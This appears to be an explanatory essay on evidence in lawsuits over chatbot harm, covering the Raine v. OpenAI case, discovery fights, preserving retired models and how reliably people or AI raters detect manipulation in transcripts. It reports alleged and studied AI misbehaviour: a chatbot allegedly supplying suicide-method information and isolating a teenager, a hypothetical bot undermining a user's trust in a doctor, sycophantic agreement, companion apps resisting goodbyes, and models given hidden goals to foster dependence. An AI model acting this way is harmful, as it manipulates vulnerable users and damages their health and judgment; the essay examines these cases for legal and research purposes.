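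Screenshots are the weakest evidence of a conversation, because anyone can change the words on a web page before capturing it. Exported files can be edited too. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show that nobody has changed the file since the hash was recorded, but not that the file was genuine before then. The company's log resolves most of these doubts, and a company that produces a log from its own servers will struggle to argue that it is fake. The parties may still dispute who was typing, especially on a shared account.

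The hearsay rule should not be a major obstacle, because Robin's lawyers would not be asking the jury to accept the bot's advice as true. Federal and California rules also define a statement as something a *person* expresses. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the California Supreme Court rejected a driver's argument that photographs and data from a red-light camera were hearsay, because the state's Evidence Code does not treat a machine as capable of making a statement.

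However, Robin's own message "I stopped taking them on Monday" is hearsay if Robin's lawyers offer it to prove when Robin stopped. They could instead offer it to show that the company's system received a warning, or rely on an exception for statements about a person's current state of mind. The company can use these messages more easily, because a plaintiff's own words can be used against the plaintiff. In wrongful-death cases, a California hearsay exception lets the defendant use the dead person's statements against the family. A December 2024 amendment to the federal rules has a similar effect.

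Robin's lawyers could use a safety score to show that a message was dangerous, but they would need evidence that the classifier is accurate. Without that evidence, they could still use the score to show that the company had a warning, if they proved that its software produced the score at the time and that the score reached a person or system able to act on it.

Under the rule of completeness, Federal Rule 106, when one side introduces part of a conversation, the other side can require any other part that the jury should in fairness consider at the same time. California's version covers the rest of the conversation on the same subject. If Robin's lawyers quote "you know your body better than he does," the company can require them to include the next line, in which the bot suggested calling a pharmacist. The rule does not require anyone to read all 5,000 replies aloud, and it does little to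 correct a misleading count.

Privacy rarely keeps a plaintiff's own log out of the case. By claiming psychological injury, Robin puts much of this material in dispute, and no privilege protects conversations with a chatbot the way one protects talks with a therapist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege," but for now judges protect users mainly through sealed filings and protective orders, which restrict who may see the material. Other people's chats are harder to obtain, and companies cite their users' privacy when they object. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two users accuse OpenAI of letting outside companies review conversations without consent. If the allegation is true, the privacy objection could lose some force. If reviewers did read Robin's chats, their notes would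 also be evidence.

### The dispute over Adam Raine's logs

Adam Raine's parents searched his devices after his death in April 2025 and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), alleges that the chatbot became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and gave him information about suicide methods. It quotes many messages and adds counts:

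- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. It gave 181 of them a confidence score above 50 percent, and 23 a score above 90 percent.
- Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- By March, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and its memory had recorded that he was 16 and called it his "primary lifeline."

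OpenAI answered in November 2025. *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*, by the Bloomberg reporter Rachel Metz, quotes the company's argument that a "full reading" of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to OpenAI, the chatbot directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of finding fault with everyone else, including Adam.

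OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the "selective portions" of the chats used in the complaint need more context. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The complaint accepts that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources, but calls them "perfunctory" and alleges that the chatbot then continued discussing the subject. OpenAI's public objection to the quotations is that they lack context, not that they are forged. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much of the conversations each kind of response made up and in what order the responses came, and neither side's published figures settle that.

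Some of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide may be among OpenAI's 100 referrals, because a reply that names a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. ChatGPT's replies also tend to be longer than users' messages, which would raise its count even if it only responded to what Adam brought up. The rise in flagged messages has a similar weakness. Adam's use grew until, according to the complaint, he and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 650 messages a day, and more messages would produce more flags even if the tone stayed the same. A rate of flags per thousand messages would distinguish a change in tone from an increase in volume.

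OpenAI's figure has no denominator either. If there had been 100 referrals, each answering a different flagged message, the other 277 flagged messages would have received none. Some of the flagged messages may be ChatGPT's own, so the number of missed occasions could be lower, but a jury can't determine from "more than 100" whether ChatGPT usually gave help when Adam needed it.

The source of the scores is also in some doubt. The complaint presents them as what OpenAI's systems recorded in real time, but the family filed it before OpenAI had to hand over internal records. Their lawyers could have produced the scores by running the messages through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which outside developers can use. If they did, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, which supports a claim of careless design, but only the log can show whether anyone at OpenAI, or any of its software,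 had a warning while Adam was alive.

The complaint alleges that the classifier rated the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, at 0 percent for self-harm risk, despite the months of earlier messages. This score complicates both sides' cases, because a jury might see a serious defect in a safety system that missed such an image, while OpenAI could reply that the image triggered no warning.

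How much the quotations prove depends on the claim. An authentic copy of a message is enough to prove that ChatGPT wrote it, and 100 good replies don't undo a dangerous one. If the claim is that ChatGPT encouraged Adam over several months, the referrals are evidence against it, and a jury needs to know how they were distributed. OpenAI's evidence of earlier risk factors raises a separate issue, whether there were other causes, and the part of it that Metz quotes relies on what Adam, a teenager, told ChatGPT.

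A fixed sampling rule would help with proportion. Before the experts read anything, the two sides would agree in writing on which parts of the log to study. In Robin's case, the rule might cover every reply that mentions the medication or the doctor, the ten messages before and the ten after each of those replies, and 400 replies chosen at random from the full 5,000.

The random part of the sample can be used to estimate how common a kind of reply was. If 10 percent of the sampled replies discourage Robin from seeing the doctor, the share in the whole conversation is probably between 7 and 13 percent. But random samples often miss rare replies. If only ten replies in the conversation told Robin to stop the pills, a sample of 400 would miss all ten about 43 percent of the time, so the rule also needs the word search.

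For Adam's log, the same approach could show how often ChatGPT gave a referral after he expressed suicidal thoughts, what it wrote in the next few replies, and whether either changed between September and April. Deciding whether a particular passage was manipulative would still require judgment.

### How claimants get the records

Before suing, a person can use California's privacy law or the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to request the personal data a company holds about them, which may include more than the standard export. Getting the rest usually requires discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other. If the company refuses, the plaintiff can ask the judge to order it to comply.

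A federal judge considers whether the material is relevant and whether the burden of producing it is proportionate to the needs of the case. Robin's own log should easily meet both tests. Requests for other users' conversations, the training data or the model itself will meet much more resistance.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines how companies and agencies have fought such requests in cases about hiring software, insurance, copyright and criminal evidence. It describes a circular demand in which the court wants the plaintiff to show why access is necessary, but the plaintiff often can't do that without seeing the material. If Robin suspects that the company's own tests showed the bot turning users against their doctors, the company can call this speculation as long as the tests stay secret.

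They list seven things that AI companies usually have and their opponents lack:

- the model, or at least the ability to run it
- the data used to train and test it
- documents about design decisions
- logs of how it behaves in use
- technical expertise
- computing power
- the infrastructure, or tools, for running and analyzing the model

Courts give the last three less attention, but a plaintiff who wins access to a model gains little if they can't afford to run it. Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. Robin's experts might not need a copy of the model if the company gave them good documentation and let them send the model thousands of test messages.

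Cen and colleagues chose their cases from personal knowledge, a casebook, news reports and legal searches, so their study can't show how often plaintiffs in AI cases fail for lack of evidence. They did make a full count for TrueAllele, a program that calculates how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. Criminal defendants have asked for its source code to look for errors, and the study found 24 proceedings with disputes over these requests. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them, under *Frye*, *Daubert* and state standards alike.

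In *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court thought that published articles, patents and validation studies gave the defense enough information. A New Jersey appeals court disagreed in *Pickett* (2021), noting that the developer or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies. The defense could also point to FST, a similar program whose code another court had ordered disclosed. Experts who examined that code found that FST dropped some data in a way that could overstate the likelihood of guilt, and that this was missing from its documentation. All three courts that ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code had heard such arguments about comparable software.

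The 21 refusals don't establish a one-in-eight chance for a chatbot plaintiff, because TrueAllele's developer was not a party to those criminal cases and courts are more reluctant to order disclosure from outsiders. OpenAI, by contrast, is a defendant. Source code also matters less for a language model, whose behavior depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. An earlier disclosure is valuable in chatbot cases too, because if one plaintiff proves that a company's tests missed a serious problem, the next has a much better argument for seeing those tests.

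To break the circle, Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges:

1. Does the plaintiff need the access, and would it help? The request fails if the plaintiff can already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.
2. Is the benefit of the requested access, divided by the risk to the company, at least as high as the same ratio for a baseline? The baseline is the least access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the elements of the legal claim.
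3. Can the company offer a safer alternative that works equally well and keeps the ratio at least as high?

Benefit means what the plaintiff would have to spend to get equivalent access another way, and risk includes how likely the damage is. Suppose Robin's baseline is the full log plus the ability to query the same model version. If the benefit is $300,000 and the risk is $100,000, the ratio is 3. The company's stored test results might cost $400,000 to recreate and pose the same risk, which gives a ratio of 4, so Robin's request for them passes the second step. A request for a copy of the weights, with a benefit of $50 million and a risk of $100 million, has a ratio of 0.5 and fails.

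All these figures are invented, and finding real ones would be the main difficulty. The company knows most about the risk and has a strong incentive to exaggerate it. The definition of benefit also fits some records poorly, because no amount of money would let Robin recreate an internal email. The test's first and third steps are easier to use, and judges already do something similar when they approve supervised inspections or samples.

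### Twenty million conversations

The most important rulings on chatbot logs so far come from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other newspapers followed. The newspapers wanted logs of ChatGPT's outputs to see how often it reproduced their articles. According to Cen and colleagues, the publishers said they learned only in November 2024 that OpenAI had not been preserving those logs, despite a letter asking it to keep evidence.

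On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). She wrote in the order that OpenAI had resisted what it called a "carte blanche" request to preserve everything at a hearing that January, citing users' wishes and privacy laws. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the order covered supposedly temporary chats and the outputs OpenAI supplies to business customers' software, which the company had previously kept for 30 days.

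In its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Judge Wang had already assured users that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever," according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He thought it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

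The general duty to preserve logs ended on 26 September 2025 by agreement between the parties. OpenAI kept the logs it had already saved and continued to preserve those connected with web domains the publishers named. In December the court ordered it to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), by the law firm Duane Morris, describes an opportunity for companies to propose narrower, more private arrangements.

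The order to produce logs is the more useful precedent for chatbot injury claims. It shows that a court will not treat user privacy as an absolute bar to disclosure, even for an enormous number of conversations by people outside the case. A similar sample could show how often a model encourages people to stop taking medication, and whether Robin's experience was typical. But anonymized logs don't show what happened to the users afterwards, so they could not establish that such replies cause harm.

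The preservation order may also have saved some evidence by accident. OpenAI may still have chats that users deleted between May and September 2025, although an injured user would have to ask a court for access. Adam Raine died a month before the order began, so it may not have saved any chats he deleted. Users also have a duty to preserve evidence, so Robin should not delete anything after deciding to sue.

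### When the company withdraws the model

A log records what a model wrote on one occasion. Experts need the model itself to find out whether it would usually write such things, and companies regularly withdraw old models. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT by 13 February, as Futurism reported. At the time, plaintiffs in several ongoing lawsuits were blaming that model for deaths.

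On 3 February, the San Francisco Superior Court paused the coordinated suits and also barred new discovery motions (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The parties still had to negotiate in good faith over existing requests, but while the pause lasted, no plaintiff in the group could file a motion to compel OpenAI to hand over or preserve the model.

There appear to be no public reports of a court ordering OpenAI to keep GPT-4o's weights, or of a litigant asking for such an order. Lawyers may have dealt with preserving the weights in private letters. The #keep4o user campaign demanded that OpenAI publish the weights, but to get the model back, not to protect evidence.

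A company can retire a model from an app without deleting it. If the company expects a lawsuit, it must keep relevant evidence even without a court order, and courts can penalize it for failing to do so. Storing a model is little burden. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would be about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The plaintiffs' petition for coordination already predicted discovery of "terabytes" of data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

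Running an old model is harder than storing it, because experts would also need suitable computers and the system instructions, memory feature, safety classifiers and software from the relevant dates. Robin's lawyers should ask for the model and all of these components by date. If they ask only for "GPT-4o," they might receive a version that Robin never used.

### Internal documents

Emails, test results and launch approvals can prove things that conversation logs cannot, such as that the company knew of a danger or had a safer design available.

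The Raine complaint shows what plaintiffs hope to find. It alleges that Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat a Google event by one day, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. It also alleges that OpenAI's published rules for the model conflicted, requiring it to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they meant, and that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's handling of self-harm with single questions, on which it scored perfectly, although real users have long conversations.

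Much of this comes from press reports, former employees' remarks and OpenAI's own publications. Internal documents could confirm or undercut it. A test report from before the launch might show that long conversations weakened the model's safeguards and that managers knew, or that the team tested for this and found nothing alarming. The best evidence for Robin would be records of an experiment in which a more agreeable version of the model kept users chatting longer but made them less willing to consult doctors, and of a later decision to release that version.

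Plaintiffs may find it easier to obtain a company's documents than its code. Cen and colleagues report that, in a suit over UnitedHealth's alleged use of an algorithm to deny care, the court granted access to documents and communications about the tool's design and purpose but refused access to its data, rules and source code.

Getting all of a company's relevant records can be hard. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors accused Meta of training its models on pirated books. A company witness testified that Meta had been unable to find evidence of what it had downloaded, but download logs from a former employee then turned up in April 2025. The plaintiffs learned of two other internal sources, which Meta had never searched, only because a document Meta produced linked to them. The court ordered further searches in November 2025, five months after the judge ruled for Meta on whether the training was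 lawful.

Companies can also claim legal privilege. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, has resisted handing over bias audits on the grounds that its lawyers directed them. Sometimes no test was ever done. In a case about disability benefits, Idaho confirmed that it had never tested its budgeting tool for accuracy or bias. Failure to test can itself be evidence of carelessness, but the plaintiff still has to find out what a test would have shown.

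Hearsay rules matter more for company emails than for the bot's replies, because emails are statements by people. Federal courts generally admit an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned the employee's job. California's rule is narrower and usually requires the company to have authorized the employee to speak for it, which tends to mean senior staff. If a junior engineer wrote in an email that "this model is making people dependent," the court in the coordinated ChatGPT cases might therefore admit the email to show that managers had received a warning, but not to prove that the model was making anyone dependent.

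## Judging whether a transcript shows manipulation

Suppose Robin's log is complete and undisputed, and the psychologist reads all 5,000 replies and concludes that the bot manipulated Robin. Before relying on that opinion, a court should want to know how often psychologists who read transcripts this way are right. No published study appears to have measured this. In forensic science, American courts accepted similar opinions for decades before anyone checked them.

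### The lesson of forensic science

Forensic examiners used to tell juries that a hair, bullet or bite mark came from a particular person or gun, based mainly on their own experience. DNA analysis, which reached the courts in the late 1980s, gave scientists a way to test such claims. In 2002 the FBI re-examined hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope, and DNA showed that in 11 percent of the matches the hairs came from different people.

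In 2009 the US National Research Council blamed problems in forensic science on the whole system rather than a few bad laboratories. Its best-known finding, quoted in Lab Manager, was that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been "rigorously shown" to link evidence reliably to a specific individual or source.

Seven years later PCAST, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, defined adequate proof. A method has foundational validity if several groups have tested it under realistic conditions and shown that the same examiner gets the same answer twice (repeatability), that different examiners get the same answer (reproducibility), and that the method is accurate, with a measured error rate. It has validity as applied if the examiner in the case has shown an ability to use it reliably, actually did so, and claims no more than the studies support.

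Researchers can't check a method step by step when it depends on human judgment, so PCAST called for "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge many samples whose true source the researchers know. It concluded that without an error rate, an examiner's statement that two samples look alike is "scientifically meaningless."

Fingerprint analysis had two such studies. PCAST calculated that false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 in an FBI study and 1 in 18 in another crime laboratory's study, figures that the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* also reports. These are upper bounds, which allow for chance variation in the sample. The observed rates were about 1 in 604 and 1 in 24. PCAST accepted fingerprint analysis as valid but rejected bite-mark analysis, because examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite.

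Prosecutors and examiners objected. On the day the report came out, the Justice Department said that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies and that the omission discredited its work. In an addendum, PCAST said it had invited the department to identify those studies. The department eventually replied that it had none to add. In 2021 it argued instead that black-box studies are not the only way to establish an error rate.

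*How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* recommends both reports to judges, but neither report is binding, and most courts kept admitting the same kinds of testimony. Some courts have limited what examiners may say. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that a firearms examiner should not have told the jury, without any caveat, that bullets came from the defendant's revolver.

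A judge might therefore admit the psychologist's reading of Robin's transcript even if no black-box study supports it. PCAST was also writing about matching evidence in criminal trials, where a mistake can send someone to prison. But its reasoning applies to any expert who examines something and says what it is.

### No answer key

Nobody can know whether a chatbot's reply was manipulative in the way that researchers running a fingerprint study know who left each print. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on what the influencer was trying to do, and on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's, it depends partly on whether the influence was hidden. Two careful experts could disagree about the same reply without either having misread it.

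When there is no known answer to check against, evaluators can write down criteria, give the transcript to several readers who know nothing about the case, and measure how often they agree. This tests whether the method is reproducible but not whether it is accurate, since all the readers could make the same mistake.

Researchers can also test human raters on planted examples of manipulation. For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had language models write conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user. They told the models to make the chatbot use a particular manipulative tactic, be persuasive, or simply be helpful. Human raters saw manipulation in 84 percent of the conversations with a planted tactic and 10 percent of the helpful ones. If the instructions are treated as the correct answers, the raters missed 16 percent of the planted cases, and the 10 percent were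 false alarms.

The raters also saw manipulation in 75 percent of the "persuasive" conversations, where the instructions can't be used to check whether the raters were right. Contro and colleagues conclude that models often resort to manipulation when asked to persuade, but the raters may have counted forceful persuasion as manipulation. Robin's case is closer to these conversations than to the ones with planted tactics, because nobody alleges that the company told its bot to turn Robin against the doctor.

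Researchers can also check whether the words changed anyone's mind. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden goal, such as making the user more dependent on it. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then ran several published tests for manipulation and unethical persuasion on the transcripts.

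The tests' results had almost no relationship with how much beliefs changed. Nearly all the correlations lay between –0.05 and 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest, 0.14, came from a general rating of persuasiveness. The tests may still have identified manipulative language correctly, because manipulation can fail and honest advice can change minds. But Robin's lawyers could not use a test result to show that the bot's replies had influenced Robin.

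### How far human readers agree

Two people who call most conversations manipulative will often agree by chance. If each labeled a random 70 percent of the conversations manipulative, they would agree on about 58 percent of them. Researchers therefore use statistics such as kappa, which measures how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they agreed every time.

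In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 17 college students whether short film dialogues contained manipulation, with three students reading each one. Agreement between readers, measured by kappa, was 0.596, which the researchers call moderate. All three readers agreed on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues in the final collection, or about 73%.

The *ChatbotManip* raters agreed with each other about as well. Their agreement on whether a chatbot was manipulative at all was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic. Agreement was lower for specific tactics, ranging from 0.59 for peer pressure to 0.17 for "negging" (undermining someone's confidence), with gaslighting at 0.38. An expert who testifies that the bot "gaslit" Robin therefore has weaker support than one who calls it manipulative.

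The score also depends on which statistic is used. The general score rises from 0.61 to 0.80 on another measure, which Contro and colleagues consider fairer when most of the conversations are manipulative. An expert could truthfully quote either number, so the other side should ask for both.

Some studies report much better agreement. In *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a paper on subtle manipulation of information, two graduate students labeled 100 samples and agreed with a kappa of 0.78. They saw the full evidence behind each sample, which someone reading only a transcript would not have.

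In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), two raters checked companion apps' replies to a user's goodbye for six tactics, such as ignoring the goodbye or pressing the user to answer. Their agreement was nearly perfect, with an alpha of at least 0.91 for every app. The researchers then analyzed only the replies on which both raters agreed. For five of the six apps, an average of 37.4 percent of those replies used at least one tactic. The sixth app's replies used none.

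The raters in that study agreed so well because their question was narrow. Almost anyone can tell whether a reply ignores a goodbye. Robin's experts could likewise ask whether each reply discourages Robin from contacting the doctor, or claims that the bot understands Robin better than other people do. If they choose the questions before anyone reads the transcript, independent readers will probably give similar answers, and the other side can repeat the test.

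Such counts don't establish manipulation by themselves. Somebody still has to argue that discouraging a patient 80 times in four months from calling a doctor exploited the patient's judgment. But that argument would rest on facts both sides can check, unlike the psychologist's overall impression.

### Language models as raters

Having people read 5,000 replies several times is expensive, so both sides will be tempted to use a language model instead. Early results were poor. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 899 dialogues that all three human readers had judged free of manipulation, and it labeled 312 of them, or 35 percent, manipulative. Llama-2-13B, a smaller model, labeled 879 of them manipulative. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake swearing and general nastiness for manipulation.

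Naming the tactic was even harder. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) tested whether models could identify denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalization in the same film dialogues. With each of the four prompting methods, models found at most 14 percent of the examples of each tactic.

Today's models read far better than those did, and some now agree with each other more than people do. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, kappa was 0.85 between a Claude model and a GPT model, compared with 0.78 between the two students. But models trained on much of the same text may agree because they share the same habits. And when human labels are the only standard, there is no way to show that a model is more accurate than the people who wrote them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of about 135,000 real conversations, people agreed with each other on 83.8 percent of labels, and the model matched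 the final labels 76.8 percent of the time. The researchers describe many of those labels as highly subjective.

The design of these comparisons can also inflate a model's score. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), a trained annotator labeled 2,123 conversations with AI companions, and those labels agreed with the models' labels at a kappa of 0.59. The annotator revised the labels after seeing the models' answers, so any accuracy score based on the revised labels partly measures how much those answers influenced the annotator.

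For *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score dialogues for 15 manipulative strategies. They told it that one extra empathetic sentence could count as manipulation, and added "Do not give 0 lightly!" A model with those instructions would find some manipulation in almost any sympathetic conversation, including many that helped the user.

Yue and colleagues compared the AI rater's scores with those of human raters on 1,680 dialogues. Some people's totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the model's mostly fell between 20 and 40. After the researchers adjusted for these differences in how raters used the scale, the correlation was 0.459, so the model's scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. The researchers consider this strong support for the AI rater because the result is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. This shows that the two sets of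 scores are related, but a court would need the model's scores to be close to the human ones.

If either side in Robin's case uses an AI rater, the other should demand the rater's exact instructions, the model version and the results of every run, including any the expert discarded.

PCAST wanted forensic scientists to replace subjective methods with objective ones, and Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* lists fingerprints, firearms and complex DNA mixtures as the priorities. An AI rater still relies on people's judgments about manipulation, which are in its instructions and training labels. A jury is less likely to notice them there, and the rater may look objective because it is software and produces a number.

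### What 1.5 million conversations showed

The largest study of this kind is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It used AI models to examine about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential," the risk that a conversation would lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, leaving 110,233. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these from "none" to "severe" against written criteria.

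Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076 percent of all conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in some areas, at roughly 5 percent of conversations about health and 8 percent of those about relationships. The usual mechanism was sycophantic agreement rather than invented facts, and users often sought that agreement and built on it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average.

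Robin's four months resemble this pattern, but the study does not measure manipulation. Sharma and colleagues are careful to use the word "potential", because a transcript rarely shows what users truly value or what they did next. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs accompanied by such signs in 0.048 percent of conversations, which they consider a lower bound.

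The evidence that the ratings are accurate is thin. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. The 96 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that was not severe.

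The problem is worse when severe cases are rare. The 0.076 percent figure represents about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly rated just 1 percent of the screened conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about 1,100 of them. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out that error rate, because even a perfect score is compatible with a rate of up to about 6 percent. The true figure could also be higher than reported, since in a separate test the first model discarded about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

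The study's descriptions of common patterns and its published criteria are more useful to Robin than its percentages. An expert could apply the same criteria to Robin's transcript, although the criteria would need to be tested on conversations that last for months.

### Robin's 335 flags

False alarms cause the same problem within a single conversation. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of manipulative replies (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 percent of harmless ones (its specificity). If 2 percent of Robin's 5,000 replies are manipulative, the detector flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 5 percent of the 4,900 harmless replies, or 245. Only 27 percent of the 335 flags are correct.

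The same detector looks much better or worse in other conversations:

| Manipulative share of 5,000 replies | Replies flagged | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 335 | 90 | 27% |
| 10% | 675 | 450 | 67% |
| 20% | 1,100 | 900 | 82% |

How far a jury can trust a detector's flag depends on what share of the AI's replies were manipulative, which the parties dispute. If 2 percent were, the detector would have to leave more than 98 percent of the harmless replies unflagged before a flag was more likely to be right than wrong.

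An expert who knows the error rates can estimate the share of manipulative replies by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. For Robin, the estimate is (6.7 – 5) ÷ (90 – 5), or 2 percent. But if the false-alarm rate for conversations like Robin's is really 6.7 percent, the estimate falls to zero, because a harmless conversation would also produce 335 flags. The expert would therefore need a very precise error rate, measured on similar conversations.

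If an expert shows the jury only the flagged passages, most of them will be false alarms. They won't look like false alarms, because they are the 245 harmless replies that most resemble manipulation. If the expert then chooses the 60 most striking passages, jurors can't tell how many harmless conversations would yield 60 that look just as bad.

Having people review the flagged replies helps, provided that they also see unflagged replies and don't know which are which. If those readers were as accurate as the detector and their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, they would confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and about 12 of the 245 wrong ones, so 87 percent of the confirmed flags would be right. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because wording that misleads a detector can also mislead a person. The experts should also run the whole procedure on long conversations from users who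 came to no harm.

The company's expert can mislead in the same way by presenting only the replies that suggested calling a pharmacist. The fixed sampling rule described earlier guards against both kinds of selection.

Judging replies one at a time could hurt Robin because it can miss manipulation that builds up gradually. "You know yourself best" is harmless on its own but may not be after weeks of criticism of the doctor. Yet the studies that tested whole conversations used short ones. The film dialogues averaged six or seven lines, and Yue and colleagues' dialogues lasted four turns. Nobody has shown that people or models can reliably recognize manipulation that builds up over 5,000 replies.

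### Knowing how the story ends

Everyone who reads Robin's transcript for the lawsuit knows that Robin ended up in hospital. Knowing the outcome makes earlier warnings look more obvious than they were, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Knowing it can also make the AI system's conduct look worse.

Knowing the outcome of a case can affect experts' judgment too. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked anesthesiologists to judge the care in a set of cases. Some read that the patient suffered temporary harm, and others read the same case with permanent harm. The share who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

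Experts' judgments can also shift toward the side that pays them. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defense, even though all used standard scoring tools. Less structured judgments about manipulation leave more room for this bias.

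Blind rating deals with both problems. An assistant could cut the transcript off before Robin stopped the pills, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and mix it with transcripts from users who stayed well. The raters would not know which side had hired them. Robin's psychologist, who has already read everything, could not be a rater but could help write the criteria.

### Whether jurors need an expert at all

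The company may argue that the jury should read the chat and decide for itself, because the transcript is in plain English and everyone has experienced flattery and pressure. Rule 702 allows expert testimony only if it helps the jury, and California limits expert opinion to subjects sufficiently beyond common experience. On this view, a psychologist who quotes the worst replies and calls them manipulative is arguing the case rather than offering expertise.

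The company is right about that kind of testimony. Research on rater agreement doesn't suggest that a psychologist can recognize manipulation in text much more reliably than a careful juror with a clear definition. Federal rules allow experts to give opinions on the question the jury must decide, but that doesn't make those opinions helpful.

Jurors may still need help understanding how people respond to an AI system. They may assume that an intelligent adult would not defer to software, or that flattery stops working once a person notices it. If research shows otherwise, an expert can tell them. California courts already allow similar testimony in child abuse cases, though not as proof that the abuse took place. In *People v. McAlpin* (1991), the state's supreme court allowed an expert to correct a misconception by explaining that parents often fail to report abuse.

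Jurors have no measured error rate either, and they know how Robin's story ended, but the law still routinely asks them to apply contested words such as "reasonable". So the lack of a validated method limits what the psychologist can claim, but it doesn't prevent Robin from using the transcript itself to prove manipulation. A judge could let the psychologist explain how isolation and dependence affect people, let blind raters report how many replies discouraged contact with the doctor, and let only the lawyers and the jury use the word "manipulated".

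## Testing how the model behaves

Even if nobody disputes that the bot wrote "you know your body better than he does," that reply alone can't show whether the bot tended to answer that way or did so once by chance, because a language model picks its words partly at random. In a replay test, an expert runs the same conversation through the same model many times, with and without a change, and counts how often similar replies appear.

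### How to replay a conversation

1. Recover the system as it stood that day, including the model version, system instructions, stored memories, sampling settings and safety software. This may require access to a withdrawn model.
2. Choose the replies to test. Both sides should agree on them before anyone runs the model, or an expert could test 50 and report the worst five.
3. Feed in the conversation up to the disputed reply, ending with Robin's last message, and let the model write the next one.
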